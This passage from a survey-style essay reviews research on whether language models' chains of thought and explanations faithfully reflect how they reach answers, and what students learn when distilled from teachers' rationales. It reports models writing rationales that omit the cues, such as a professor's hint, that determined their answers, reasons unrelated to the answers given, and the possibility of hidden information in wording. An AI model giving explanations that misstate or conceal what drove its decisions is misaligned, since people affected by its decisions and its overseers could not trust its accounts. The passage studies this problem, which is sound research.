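In another test, a second model rewrote one sentence of the original model's reasoning to contain an error, and the original model continued from there. One question said that 30% of a population own a television and that 24% of those own at least four. The original model had correctly worked out that 7.2% of the population own at least four. When the second model changed the 24% in this reasoning to 20%, the original model calculated 6%, found that this was not one of the options, and chose 4.67%. Its answer clearly depended on the figure in its reasoning.

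| Task | Accuracy without rationale | Accuracy with rationale | AOC, truncation | AOC, mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra word problems (AQuA) | 28% | 43% | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| Logic questions from a Chinese civil service exam (LogiQA) | 42% | 43% | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| Choosing how a text continues (HellaSwag) | 71% | 66% | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| Elementary science (OpenBookQA) | 82% | 84% | 0.07 | 0.15 |
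| Easier school science (ARC Easy) | 96% | 96% | 0.02 | 0.07 |

The chain of thought changed the answer more than 60% of the time on the algebra problems, but less than 10% of the time on the three school-science tasks. A model can also rely on its chain of thought without becoming much more accurate. On the logic questions, the chain of thought barely improved accuracy, yet the model relied on it more than it did on any other task except algebra.

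The remaining edits test whether a model uses the text in a way readers can't see. A model could hide information in its choice of words, so Lanham and colleagues had another model paraphrase the start of each chain without seeing the question. Accuracy stayed about the same, which is evidence against hidden information. They also replaced whole chains with rows of dots to see whether extra tokens alone would help. They found no gain in their 2023 model, but filler text does improve GPT-6 Astra's mathematics scores, as described above.

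Smaller models often relied more on what they wrote. On seven of the eight tasks, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer after writing a chain of thought more often than the 175-billion-parameter model did. On addition problems, reliance fell as the models got larger and as the sums got easier. This fits the argument that a model has to use its rationale when it can't solve the problem without one. A comparison of reliance before and after training therefore needs to account for how much better the model has become at answering without a rationale.

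These scores describe a whole task, but someone affected by a decision wants to know about that decision. *On the Impact of Fine-Tuning on Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2024) adapts the tests to single answers. If a rationale has ten sentences and the model gives the same answer when dots replace the last six, those six count as unfaithful. This rule is harsh because the first four sentences may settle the question and the rest may be a real check of the result.

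Editing a rationale can make the answer seem to depend on it more or less than it does. Barez and colleagues point out that a rationale with a step missing may be unlike anything the model would write itself. If the answer changes, that may be because the text is strange rather than because the step is gone. Conversely, a model that notices an inserted mistake, corrects it in writing and reaches its original answer would seem to have ignored its rationale. If an edit comes before a sentence that states the conclusion, the model can copy the conclusion, which is why Lanham and colleagues paraphrased only the beginnings of rationales.

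A model that passes a test may still leave out part of how it decided, such as the loan student's use of the postcode. Failing does not prove that an explanation is false, either. Lanham and colleagues note that reasoning written after the decision can still be faithful, just as a person can correctly explain a choice they have already made.

### Do the answer and the explanation depend on the same input?

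Some explanations consist only of words picked out from the input. For these, an experimenter can delete words and measure the effect on the probability *P* that the model gives to its original answer. Let *x* be the full input and *r* the words that make up the explanation:

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = P(\hat{y} \mid x) - P(\hat{y} \mid x \text{ without } r)$$

$$\text{sufficiency} = P(\hat{y} \mid x) - P(\hat{y} \mid r \text{ alone})$$

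A faithful explanation should have high comprehensiveness, because the model loses confidence without the words it cites, and a sufficiency score near zero, because those words are enough on their own. In the example of the man leaning over a truck, the model might give "contradiction" a probability of 0.95. If this falls to 0.30 without "nobody" and is 0.90 with "nobody" alone, that word has a comprehensiveness of 0.65 and a sufficiency of 0.05. If the probability is 0.94 without "a man leans over" and 0.40 with only those words, the scores are 0.01 and 0.55, so that phrase is a poor explanation of the answer.

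Deleting words leaves an odd input, so these scores share a weakness with edits to the rationale. They also make redundant words appear unimportant, because deleting one word has little effect if another is enough to produce the answer.

Free-text explanations often contain words that are not in the input. *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales* (Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith, 2020) shows why the sufficiency test doesn't apply to them. One question is what people are trying to do when they eat a hamburger with friends, and the human explanation is that a hamburger with friends usually indicates a good time. The explanation is reasonable, but it was written to accompany the question and makes little sense without it. On two versions of a commonsense dataset, models given both the question and the human explanation were 5.6 and 12.2 points more accurate than models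 given only the explanation. On e-SNLI the difference was about 1 point, probably because Camburu and colleagues had asked for explanations that made sense on their own.

Wiegreffe and colleagues therefore looked for signs that a model's answer and its free-text explanation come from connected processes. They ran two tests on a 220-million-parameter version of T5 that writes an answer followed by an explanation.

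The first test, robustness equivalence, adds random noise to the numbers that represent the input words inside the model. If the answers and the explanations start to fail at very different noise levels, the two can't be closely connected. They failed at similar levels. On one dataset, accuracy dropped most sharply as the variance of the noise rose from 15 to 20, and the explanations were least useful at 20. For the hamburger question, the model still answered "have fun" and gave a sensible reason at 15, but it did neither at 20.

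The second, feature importance agreement, compares the input words that matter for each output. The importance of a word comes from how much the model's scores for the tokens it wrote would change if the word's internal representation changed slightly:

$$a_{\text{answer}}(i) = \sum_{k \,\in\, \text{answer}} \left\lVert \frac{\partial \ell_k}{\partial x_i} \right\rVert_1 \qquad a_{\text{explanation}}(i) = \sum_{k \,\in\, \text{explanation}} \left\lVert \frac{\partial \ell_k}{\partial x_i} \right\rVert_1$$

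Here *xᵢ* is the representation of input word *i*, and *ℓₖ* is the score of output token *k* before the model converts scores into probabilities. The researchers masked the 10%, 20% or 30% of words that mattered most for the answer, retrained the model on the masked data so that the gaps would be familiar, and measured how good its explanations were. They also masked the words that mattered most for the explanation and measured how good the answers were. In both tests, masking these words did more harm than masking random words.

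Wiegreffe and colleagues describe these properties as necessary but not sufficient for a faithful explanation. Enough noise will ruin everything a model writes, so it is fairly weak evidence of faithfulness when the prediction and explanation fail together. Neither test checks whether the explanation names the features the model used. For example, the word "nobody" could lead a model both to choose "contradiction" and to select a stock sentence about the man touching the truck. The word would be important for both outputs, but a reader couldn't learn that from the explanation.

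### What do these tests measure?

Jacovi and Goldberg define faithfulness in terms of the process that produced the answer, and none of these tests shows that process in full. Lanham and colleagues concede that without independent knowledge of the process, they can't confirm that any chain of thought is faithful or work out how much weight to give each of their tests.

Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, conclude that such tests measure self-consistency, which is whether a model's outputs agree with one another, and that researchers should stop calling them measures of faithfulness. They propose their own consistency measure, CC-SHAP. Zaman and Srivastava describe it as comparing how much each part of the input contributes to the answer with how much it contributes to the reasoning.

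The criticism is right about what the tests can prove, but inconsistency is still informative. If a model says that it decides on income, and its decisions change with the postcode and never with income, the explanation is unfaithful however the model works internally. Consistency is weaker evidence, because it has been shown only for the inputs the experimenter tried.

Barez and colleagues break faithfulness into four requirements, all of which an explanation has to meet:

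- **Causal relevance:** changing a step, for example by replacing it with its opposite, should affect the conclusion.
- **Causal dependence:** the conclusion should result from the stated reasoning rather than from some other cause.
- **Completeness:** the explanation should include every factor that was critical to the answer, though not every internal computation.
- **Soundness:** the steps should follow the appropriate standards of reasoning, such as logic or law.

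The last requirement, soundness, is debatable because an accurate report of a model's bad reasoning would be unsound. Barez and colleagues acknowledge this and say they don't apply soundness strictly. The other three requirements help to classify the tests. Edits to the rationale help test relevance and dependence, while planted cues mainly test completeness.

Zaman and Srivastava object to treating an incomplete explanation as an unfaithful one. They argue that any written account of a model's parallel computation will leave things out. They accept that an admission rate is a useful measure of whether a model reports a known influence, but deny that failing to mention a hint shows that the rest of the rationale is false.

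To support this, they reran the cue test on three models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. The cues were a sentence saying that a Stanford professor favoured an answer, a hint in the prompt's metadata, and black squares marking an option. In every setting, at least 80% of the rationales failed to mention a cue that had changed the answer. They then tested the rationales that omitted the cue in other ways. When they replaced the whole rationale with three dots, the answer changed in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in up to 60% for one model. They also trained models to forget individual reasoning steps. For the smallest model, forgetting some step changed the answer in at least half of the cases where this test could be run. Many of the rationales that omitted the cue were evidently connected to the answer in some way.

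Their next argument is that models often would mention the cue if given more chances. They sampled many rationales per question, and kept the *n* that led to the hinted answer. If *c* of those mention the cue, the chance that at least one of *k* does is:

$$\text{faithful@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

With the professor's hint, one model's score reached nearly 0.9 at *k* = 16, while the other two models stayed below 0.5. With the other cues, the score hardly rose. Zaman and Srivastava interpret the rise with the professor's hint as a sign that the single rationales were incomplete. They argue that if lucky draws had caused it, the score would have risen similarly for every type of cue.

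The rise in faithful@*k* is their weakest evidence, because the score has to rise with *k* whenever a model mentions the cue at all. If 10 out of 100 rationales mention it, faithful@1 is 10% and faithful@16 is about 84%. If the model mentions another cue once in a thousand rationales, faithful@16 is still under 2%. A steep curve for one cue and a flat one for another may therefore only reflect how often the model mentions each cue in a single rationale. A person affected by a decision normally sees one explanation, so the score that matters to them is faithful@1.

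Their strongest evidence comes from causal mediation analysis, which separates the effect a hint has through the rationale from the effect it has directly. Let *x* and *c* be the question and rationale without the hint, *x*ₕ and *c*ₕ the same with it, and *p* the probability the model gives to the hinted answer. Averaged over questions:

$$\text{direct effect} = p(x_h, c) - p(x, c) \qquad \text{indirect effect} = p(x, c_h) - p(x, c)$$

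Suppose the model gives the hinted answer a probability of 10% without the hint. If adding the hint but keeping the old rationale raises this to 30%, the direct effect is 20 points. If leaving out the hint but inserting the rationale the model wrote after seeing it raises the probability from 10% to 50%, the indirect effect is 40 points. With the professor's hint, the indirect effect was reliably different from zero for all three models and all three datasets, even though the rationales didn't mention the professor. The rationales therefore influenced the answer rather than only justifying one that was already fixed.

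But an argument can influence a decision without revealing what prompted the argument. A model that reads the professor's opinion may write a one-sided case for option B, which will then push the model towards B. The rationale helps produce the answer, but a reader still can't tell that the model would have argued for C if the professor had preferred C. Mediation analysis shows whether the answer causally depends on the rationale, but it doesn't make up for the rationale's failure to mention the professor's opinion.

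In reply to Zaman and Srivastava, Barez and colleagues accept that cue tests can overstate unfaithfulness, but say that any notable amount of it is dangerous. They describe a chain of thought that leaves out a shortcut the model took as lossy rather than false, and as useful once someone has validated it. But they call it actively misleading if it omits a cue that determined the answer. The remaining disagreement is therefore mostly about whether a chain of thought that omits such a cue is incomplete or false.

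An experimenter can often tell whether an explanation matches the decision by changing the feature it cites. Suppose a loan model's explanation for refusing an applicant cites low income, but the model is known to respond to postcode as well. If raising the income while keeping the postcode fixed changes the refusal to an approval, the stated reason was real but incomplete. If the model still refuses at any income, the stated reason was probably false. A cue test that records only whether the explanation mentions the postcode gives the same result in both cases, because the explanation omits it in both.

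## What does a student learn from its teacher's explanations?

To find out which part of a rationale a student learns from, researchers damage the rationales before training. They shuffle the words, substitute a solution to a different problem or make the steps false, and then measure how well the student answers. If it answers as well as a student trained on intact rationales, it can't have needed what the damage destroyed.

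### Rationales that follow the answer

Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace (2024), in *Investigating Mysteries of CoT-Augmented Distillation*, ran an early version of this experiment. Mistral-7B, the teacher, wrote rationales for three sets of multiple-choice questions about common sense and elementary science. The students were GPT-2, Phi-1.5 and Gemma-2B, all small even for 2024. GPT-2 scored as follows on CommonsenseQA, which has five options per question:

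| Text used for training | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Answer only | 63.1% |
| Rationale, then answer | 67.2% |
| Answer, then rationale | 70.9% |
| Shuffled rationale, then answer | 34.6% |
| Answer, then shuffled rationale | 69.6% |

All three students did best on all three datasets when the rationale came after the answer. A rationale that follows the answer can only help during training, when learning to predict the rationale adjusts the same parameters the student uses to answer. The better scores are therefore not evidence that the student chooses its answers for the reasons it gives.

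This required very little of the text. The rationales averaged 36 tokens, and Wadhwa and colleagues kept only the 15 that most influenced the answers of a GPT-2 student that wrote its rationale before its answer. For a question about whether a nerd or a bodybuilder would pitch a baseball faster, the tokens they kept included "strength", "throw" and "faster". Placing the kept tokens after the answer raised GPT-2's score to 71.3%, or 71.2% when they were in random order. With fifteen words that were merely similar in meaning to the answer, it scored 63.8%, about the same as with no rationale. The student therefore seems to learn connections, such as the one between bodybuilders, strength and throwing, without needing the argument that joins them.

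Shuffling the rationale greatly reduced accuracy when it came before the answer, but this is weak evidence that students normally follow the argument. On a dataset with two options per question, where guessing would get 50%, the three students trained to write shuffled rationales first scored between 21% and 45%, so they must often have failed to give a usable answer. When Wadhwa and colleagues replaced words with a mask symbol instead, the students often wrote mask symbols until they reached the length limit.

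The teacher had also seen the correct answers, and the sample rationale about the baseball pitch starts with "The answer is B because". A student that learns to write this has to choose B before it gives a reason, even though the format nominally puts the rationale first. This makes the comparison between the two orders less clean. The content of the rationales did help somewhat, since meaningless filler before the answer also improved GPT-2's scores, up to about 11 tokens, but never by as much as real rationales did.

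### Wrong reasons for right answers

*Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* (Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2025) trained students on false rationales that, unlike shuffled words, were readable. Each was paired with the correct answer. One question lists Morus Hasratyan's jobs and asks where else he worked while employed at Haigazian University. The correct rationale first classifies the question as one about something that happened "during" something else, then cites the relevant fact, that he worked at the History Museum of Armenia from 1964 to 1975. The false version gives a wrong category and an irrelevant job. Because a program built the rationales from these two steps, the researchers could check each step in the students' own output.

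| Student and dataset | No rationale | Correct rationales | False rationales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, questions about dates | 60.3% | 52.9% | 63.9% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, web search queries | 3.4% | 26.3% | 20.3% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, simple stories | 97.9% | 94.4% | 95.2% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, questions about dates | 44.7% | 39.6% | 45.6% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, web search queries | 33.4% | 33.7% | 28.9% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, simple stories | 96.5% | 94.4% | 86.2% |

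Students trained on false rationales did better than those trained on correct ones in three of the six comparisons. A larger student, Llama-3.1-8B, scored 82.0% on the questions about dates when trained on correct rationales, 79.3% when trained on false ones, and 82.9% when trained on answers alone.

On the question about Hasratyan, the Llama student trained on false rationales cited a job at an air force college in 1959 and then correctly answered that he worked at the museum. Its training data had taught it to write a false reason and answer on some other basis, so this doesn't show how often students depart from honest rationales. It does show that ordinary fine-tuning can produce a model like the postcode student, whose answers are good but whose stated reasons are unrelated to them.

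Bhambri and colleagues go further and conclude that correct steps and correct answers are independent in these students, because a statistical test found no significant association between them. But that result doesn't prove there is no association, and they ran the test on students trained on false rationales, where one would expect the association to be weak.

They also asked which rationales people find easiest to follow. Four groups of 25 people each rated one kind of rationale for the questions about dates, scoring it out of 5. The correct two-step rationales scored between 4.6 and 4.9 on measures such as whether readers understood the reasoning, while raw chains of thought from DeepSeek-R1 scored between 3.3 and 3.5. Readers also found R1's text far more mentally demanding (4.65 against 2.31). Yet students trained on R1's chains were the most accurate in every case but one, and those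 trained on the two-step rationales were the least accurate. R1's chains are much longer, which may account for some of the difference. A developer who wants both an accurate student and a readable explanation may need a different text for each.

### The structure of long chains of thought

Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, tested what a student learns from the long chains of thought that reasoning models such as R1 write. They trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 4,618 correct chains from the reasoning model QwQ-32B-Preview, then trained fresh copies of the original Qwen model on damaged versions of those chains.

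| Chains used for training | Average score on four mathematics tests |
|---|---|
| None | 56.7% |
| Correct chains | 66.3% |
| Chains that end in a wrong answer | 63.1% |
| 70% of digits replaced at random | 62.0% |
| All digits replaced at random | 2.7% |
| Phrases such as "wait" removed | 63.0% |
| All steps shuffled | 56.1% |
| All steps replaced by steps from other problems | 44.5% |

Replacing every digit in the chains ruined the student's performance, so the paper's subtitle, "Structure, not content, is what matters!", is too strong. But a surprising amount of nonsense in the chains did little harm. The student could already solve 84.8% of the problems on one test before this training, so it didn't need to learn arithmetic from the chains. It lacked practice in working at length and revising.

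When the steps in the teacher's explanations were out of order, the student learned only the outward signs of reconsidering. More than 92% of its responses began with a word such as "Alternatively" or "Wait", before it had written anything to reconsider.

The order of steps matters much less to a model reading a finished chain of reasoning than to a model writing one, which needs each step to follow from the earlier ones. In *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains* (2026), models still found the right answer 83% of the time when given mathematical chains with all the natural language removed and the lines shuffled. *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* (2025) uses the writer's dependence on order to defend against copying, by moving each intermediate conclusion in front of the working that supports it. People can still read the result easily, but a student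 trained on it would have to state conclusions before working them out.

Larger experiments confirm that students can learn from chains with wrong answers. Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*, sampled 48,000 chains for 3,000 mathematics problems, of which 22,222 reached the right answer and 25,778 didn't. Students trained only on the wrong chains were 97.7% as accurate as students trained on the right ones, and improved 94.7% as much. They also got better at the training problems. Qwen3-4B solved about 13% of these before training, 36.4% after training on correct chains and 34.6% after training on wrong ones, so it wasn't simply memorising the wrong answers.

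Yu and colleagues also trained an 8-billion-parameter student on 444 problems that it could already solve at least seven times out of eight. It improved on other problems nearly as much as when trained on 3,000 random ones. They conclude that long chains mainly teach a way of working, such as breaking a problem into parts and following a derivation through, rather than new facts. That fits their results well, but most of their students were base models, which have had no training in answering questions, so some of the improvement may come from learning to set out an answer and finish it.

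A wrong final answer is also only a rough sign of a bad explanation, because a long chain may contain a single mistake. In *Stepwise-Querying*, students trained on unfiltered text did better than students trained only on text with correct answers. Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Shape of Thought*, found that a small student learned more competition mathematics from a larger model's wrong-answer chains than from correct solutions written by people. They attribute this partly to wording, because the model's text was easier for the student to predict from the start, and human solutions became more useful once a language model had paraphrased them.

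Wrong answers reduce the gains from training much more on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines three or four given numbers to reach a target. The three students could solve almost none of these puzzles before training. They solved 34% to 38% after training on correct chains, but only 16% to 21% after training on wrong ones. A student can learn from a flawed demonstration if it can already do the steps; otherwise it has to learn them from the text.

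### When the steps have to be right

The difficulty of the test can hide this effect. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) trained small models from scratch on machine-generated word problems in which a program can check every step. For example, a model might be given the number of manatees in each salt marsh and the number of organs of each kind in a manatee, and have to calculate the number of organs in a marsh. The training problems had up to 15 operations, and the test problems had up to 23.

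| Solutions used for training | Up to 15 operations | 15 operations | 20 operations | 23 operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | 100.0% | 98.8% | 83.3% | 58.0% |
| First 10% of sentences shuffled together | 99.9% | 98.5% | 83.9% | 60.1% |
| First 30% of sentences shuffled together | 98.6% | 74.9% | 43.5% | 27.8% |
| Taken from a different problem | 81.7% | 19.9% | 16.5% | 17.4% |
| None | 87.6% | 24.7% | 18.0% | 17.7% |

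A model that always answered zero would get about 15% right. In the first column, a student trained to write solutions to entirely different problems still gets 82% right. Most of the test problems in that column are short enough for the student to answer without useful working, so this score doesn't show that a solution's content hardly matters. On problems with 15 operations, the irrelevant solutions are nearly useless and do slightly worse than no solution at all.

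Puduppully and colleagues emphasise the second row, where students did as well as those trained on valid solutions even though none of their solutions passed the checker. But the damage was mild. It affected only the opening sentences, which mostly set up quantities for later use, and left the names and values of those quantities in place. This row shows that a solution can be useful without being readable from start to finish, but it doesn't show that a student can do without the steps.

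The same experiments test whether a student learns which quantities to compute or only copies how much its training solutions compute. On problems with 15 operations, students trained on solutions with no unnecessary steps wrote such solutions 99.9% of the time. Students trained on solutions that computed every quantity in the problem did so 40% of the time. Both groups had learned to write solutions like those in their training text.

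But a student could learn either of two rules from the valid solutions. Every training question asked for the last quantity in the chain of calculations, so computing only what the question required gave the same solution as computing everything that led to the end of the chain. Only new cases can separate these rules. When the researchers asked about a quantity in the middle of the chain instead, the share of correct solutions with unnecessary steps rose from 0.4% to 3.7%, and from 1.3% to 9.6% on problems with more irrelevant facts. They take this as evidence that the student wasn't selecting what the question needed. It could equally be evidence that the student hadn't learned the shortcut, since over 90% of the correct solutions still contained nothing unnecessary. Here the student mostly learned the intended rule, although the training data fit both.

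Some procedures have no steps a student can usefully copy. In *A Verifiable Search Is Not a Learnable Chain-of-Thought*, Patel (2026) wrote a program that solves 71% of a set of puzzles in which symbols stand for digits. The program guesses, checks and backtracks. Patel turned its steps into chains of thought and trained a 30-billion-parameter student on them, but the student solved no more than 7% of the puzzles in any of eleven versions. It did the arithmetic correctly on at least 97% of lines, but its decisions to keep or drop a candidate were right only 16% to 57% of the time. In one case it correctly worked out that 6 × 4 ends in 4, the digit it needed, then wrote that nothing matched and dropped the right candidate.

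When Patel gave the student a key showing which digit each symbol stood for, accuracy on the same puzzles rose from 3% to 57%, because each step then followed from the ones before it. Without the key, the student had learned to write text that looked like a check but not to use the result.

### Explanations written to fit a known answer

A teacher can't always solve the problems its developers want to use, so they often show it the correct answer and ask for reasoning that leads there. The result is called an answer-conditioned rationale. The workers who wrote e-SNLI's explanations saw the correct labels, and Hendriks and colleagues showed their teacher the answers too. For one of its methods, *Reasoning-Trace Collapse* (2026) gave GPT-5-mini each question with its correct answer and asked for the reasoning steps between them.

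Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models*, measured how a student is affected when its teacher sees the correct answer before writing its reasoning. They used Qwen3-8B as both teacher and student, so the student could not benefit from a stronger teacher. The teacher wrote chains of thought for a set of mathematics problems under two prompts. One prompt gave only the problem, while the other also gave the correct answer and asked for reasoning that arrives at it. They kept only chains with correct final answers, and only for the 935 problems where both prompts produced such a chain. They then trained a student on each set of chains in the same way. The scores are averages over three training runs, and the losses are calculated from unrounded scores.

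| Test | Answer hidden from teacher | Answer shown to teacher | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grade-school mathematics (GSM8K) | 95.4% | 90.5% | 4.9 |
| Competition mathematics (MATH-500) | 95.1% | 78.9% | 16.2 |
| Harder competition mathematics (AIME) | 71.7% | 44.4% | 27.2 |
| Multiple choice, general knowledge (MMLU) | 54.8% | 54.0% | 0.8 |
| Multiple choice, graduate science (GPQA) | 37.6% | 40.2% | −2.6 |

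Before this training, Qwen3-8B scored 95.2% on MATH-500. Training on chains written without the answer left the score unchanged, but training on chains written towards the answer lowered it substantially. The loss grew with difficulty, from nothing on the easiest MATH-500 problems to about 20 points on the hardest. The small differences on the multiple-choice tests are within the noise. Lee and colleagues suggest that these tests need little derivation, so the training can do less damage.

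The main symptom was that the teacher stated the answer early. It did so in the first fifth of the chain 47.4% of the time when it was given the answer, compared with 26.6% when it wasn't. The student learned to do this too. On test problems, where it wasn't given the answer, it stated its eventual answer early 48.7% of the time, compared with 36.5% for the other student. The gap was still 9.4 points on problems that both students and the original model solved, so bad guesses on hard problems don't fully explain it.

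A teacher that has been given the answer can easily state it early, but a student has to guess. On problems where both students reached an answer, the one trained on answer-conditioned chains was 9.5 points less accurate. It also failed to reach an answer on 7.4% of problems, compared with 0.4% for the other student. Although its training chains were shorter than the other student's, it wrote longer ones on the test, apparently because its training included no examples of finding an answer that isn't known in advance.

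Several further experiments support this account:

- Lee and colleagues cut the chains written without the answer to the length of the others. The student still scored 95.0% on MATH-500, so length wasn't the cause.
- They separated the answer-conditioned chains by where the answer first appeared. Training on the 438 chains that stated it early gave 64.2%, and training on the other 497 gave 86.2%. Chains written without the answer for the same two groups of problems gave 94.0% and 94.8%.
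- From each of those 438 chains they deleted the single line that first stated the answer, typically about 1.4% of the text. The score rose from 64.2% to 88.8%.

The wording of the prompt affected the student's score more than whether the teacher knew the answer. When the prompt showed the teacher the answer but told it to derive the answer from scratch and reveal it only at the end, the student scored 90.7%. Two instructions that were more neutral gave 93.7% and 94.3%, close to the 95.1% for chains written by a teacher that hadn't seen the answer.

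### Why the filter misses the problem

Write *P* for the teacher's probabilities, *q* for the question, *a* for the correct answer and *r* for the chain. With the usual filter for correct answers, the two procedures are:

$$\text{answer hidden: } r \sim P(r \mid q), \text{ kept if } r \text{ ends in } a$$

$$\text{answer shown: } r \sim P(r \mid q, a), \text{ kept if } r \text{ ends in } a$$

Whether the teacher writes its chains with the answer hidden or shown, the filter keeps only those that end in the correct answer, so both sets have perfect final-answer accuracy. When the answer is hidden, the teacher works from the question alone, as the student will have to. When the answer is shown, the chain can depend on information that the student won't have. Checking each step for errors might not reveal this, because a correct answer isn't an error even if the chain states it too early. A developer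 would have to look at where the answer appears or keep a record of how the teacher produced each chain.

The damage also occurs in other models and in programming. Lee and colleagues repeated the experiment with eight models, each trained on its own chains, and the loss on MATH-500 ranged from 1.2 to 29.8 points. Models that moved the answer further forward when they could see it tended to lose more (a correlation of 0.96, though over only eight models, most of them trained once). Qwen3-8B also lost 14.8 points when it learned from one unrelated teacher and 10.2 when it learned from another. On programming problems, the share of tasks solved fell from 68.3% to 58.8%, although every program in the training data had passed its tests. The result for a smaller student, Qwen3-1.7B, is much less reliable. It lost 6.9 points on average, but the three runs gave losses of 16.8 and 4.0 points and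 a gain of 0.2.

Many developers show the teacher the answer only for problems it has failed to solve. Lee and colleagues found that this still lowered Qwen3-8B's score by 4 points. *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning* (2026), a study of medical questions, attributes about a quarter of the increase in a student's reasoning errors to the 4.3% of rationales that the teacher wrote while seeing the answer. *Recursive Offline Distillation via Entropy Gain Sampling and Answer Mixing* (2026), however, found that students improved when developers used answers only to replace or correct failed attempts, though they got worse when the teacher saw the answer every time.

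When the model writing the explanations is given the correct answers, the best results come from questions that come with their own evidence. In *Beyond the Answer* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026), the student first drafts a rationale from a set of documents. If its answer is wrong, a second model is given the correct answer and repairs the draft using the documents. The developers keep the repaired draft only if an unchanged copy of the student can recover the correct answer from it. Qwen3-8B answered 58.4% of questions correctly after training on the selected rationales, compared with 56.2% after training on answers alone. On a related test it hadn't trained on, the figures were 68.6% and 47.9%.

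That comparison involves whole training recipes, so it doesn't isolate the effect of showing the answer. It is still compatible with the result on mathematics, because a rationale that cites a document relies on something the student can also see, unlike a derivation that opens with its own result.

### When does the content matter?

The results conflict less than they seem to, because the rationales were used in different ways. When the rationale follows the answer, it serves only as extra training signal, and containing the right words matters more than making a sound argument. When the rationale comes first but the student can easily answer without it, as with short word problems or the questions about dates, false or irrelevant content does limited harm. When the student can't solve a problem without intermediate steps, those steps have to be sound enough to compute the answer from.

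The kind of error matters as well as the amount. Random digits are wrong in a different way each time, so the student has no particular mistake to learn, and if it knows arithmetic it can ignore many of these errors. An answer stated too early is a consistent pattern, so the student learns it. This is probably why a student can train on thousands of false calculations with little harm, yet lose 16 points when trained on chains in which every final answer is correct.

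## When training on explanations improves the answers, do the reasons improve too?

The experiments on damaged rationales mostly scored students on their answers. Two studies from 2026 also checked the reasons students gave after learning from a stronger model. In both, the answers got better while the reasons got worse. But each study checked a different property of the reasons, and a student could get worse on one without getting worse on the other.

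### True, supported and causally active reasons

A reason is true if it is correct about the world, and supported if the evidence in front of the model backs it up. It is causally active if it helped to produce the answer. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) shows how a reason can be supported without being causally active. A model reads two documents, one stating that the capital of Germany is Berlin and the other praising Berlin's nightlife. When asked for the capital, it answers "Berlin" and cites the first document. The answer is true and the document supports it. But the model may have already known the answer and picked a document that agreed, so the document had no influence. A reader couldn't tell, because the text would be the same either way. A reason can also be supported and causally active without being true. If the document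 wrongly named Bonn as the capital and the model followed it, the document would support and cause a false answer.

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, measured how often a model changes its citation when words from its answer are copied into another document. One model correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*, and cited an article about Ledger. The researchers then copied four words of that answer to the end of a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but now cited the cartoon summary, although the article about Ledger was still available. On three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, copying words this way moved the citation for 9% to 15% of the model's claims. The rate was about the same for three models that other groups had trained further by rewarding correct answers.

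A correct rationale may also fail to determine the answer. After Bhambri and colleagues trained a small Llama student on correct rationales, it wrote a correct rationale followed by a wrong answer on up to 51.8% of questions about dates.

### Evidence bypass

*Better Answers, Weaker Evidence Control* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether students use the document they are reading. The students answered questions from two datasets about scientific papers. QASPER has 5,049 questions about 1,585 papers on language processing, and PeerQA has 579 questions from reviews of 208 papers.

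For each test question, the researchers made a matched document, a copy of the paper with one fact changed so that it supports a different answer. An edit might turn a drop of 4.2 points into a drop of 0.4, or "improves calibration" into "worsens calibration". They updated every passage that depended on the fact and left the question and the rest of the paper unchanged. Automatic checks and human reviewers then confirmed that the edited paper supported only the new answer.

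A student that relies on the paper should change its answer. Evidence bypass occurs when a student answers correctly from the original paper and then repeats that answer for the edited one. If *a* is the answer the original paper supports, *ŷ* is the student's answer to the original and *ŷ*ₑ is its answer to the edited version, the rate is:

$$\text{bypass} = \frac{\text{number of questions where } \hat{y} = a \text{ and } \hat{y}_e = a}{\text{number of questions where } \hat{y} = a}$$

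A program scored the answers against stored lists of acceptable forms, so neither accuracy nor bypass depends on another model's judgement.

The main student was Qwen3-4B, with 4 billion parameters, and the teacher had 30 billion. Xu and colleagues compared the untrained student with three trained versions. One learned from answers alone, and another learned to copy the teacher's reasoning traces that ended in correct answers. The third learned by on-policy distillation, which several developers now use for large models, including Qwen3, MiMo-V2-Flash and GLM-5 (*Revisiting On-Policy Distillation*, 2026).

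A student that copies traces practises on text the teacher wrote, but in use it has to continue from its own text, including its own mistakes. On-policy distillation closes this gap. The student writes a response, and at every token the training compares the student's probabilities for the next token with the teacher's. It then adjusts the student to reduce the difference:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{on-policy}} = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim P_S}\left[\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\sum_{v} P_S(v \mid q, D, y_{<t}) \,\log\frac{P_S(v \mid q, D, y_{<t})}{P_T(v \mid q, D, y_{<t})}\right]$$

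Here *q* is the question, *D* is the document, *y* is the student's response and *y*₍<t₎ is the part of it before token *t*. *P*ₛ and *P*ₜ are the student's and the teacher's probabilities, and *v* runs over every possible next token. The inner sum is the reverse KL divergence, which is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities. It is about 1.76 if the student gives two candidate tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 while the teacher gives them 0.1 and 0.9.

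| Training of Qwen3-4B (QASPER) | Accuracy, original papers | Accuracy, edited papers | Bypass | Declines to answer when the evidence is deleted | Claims the paper supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.0% | 44.5% | 20.1% | 22.0% | 69.8% |
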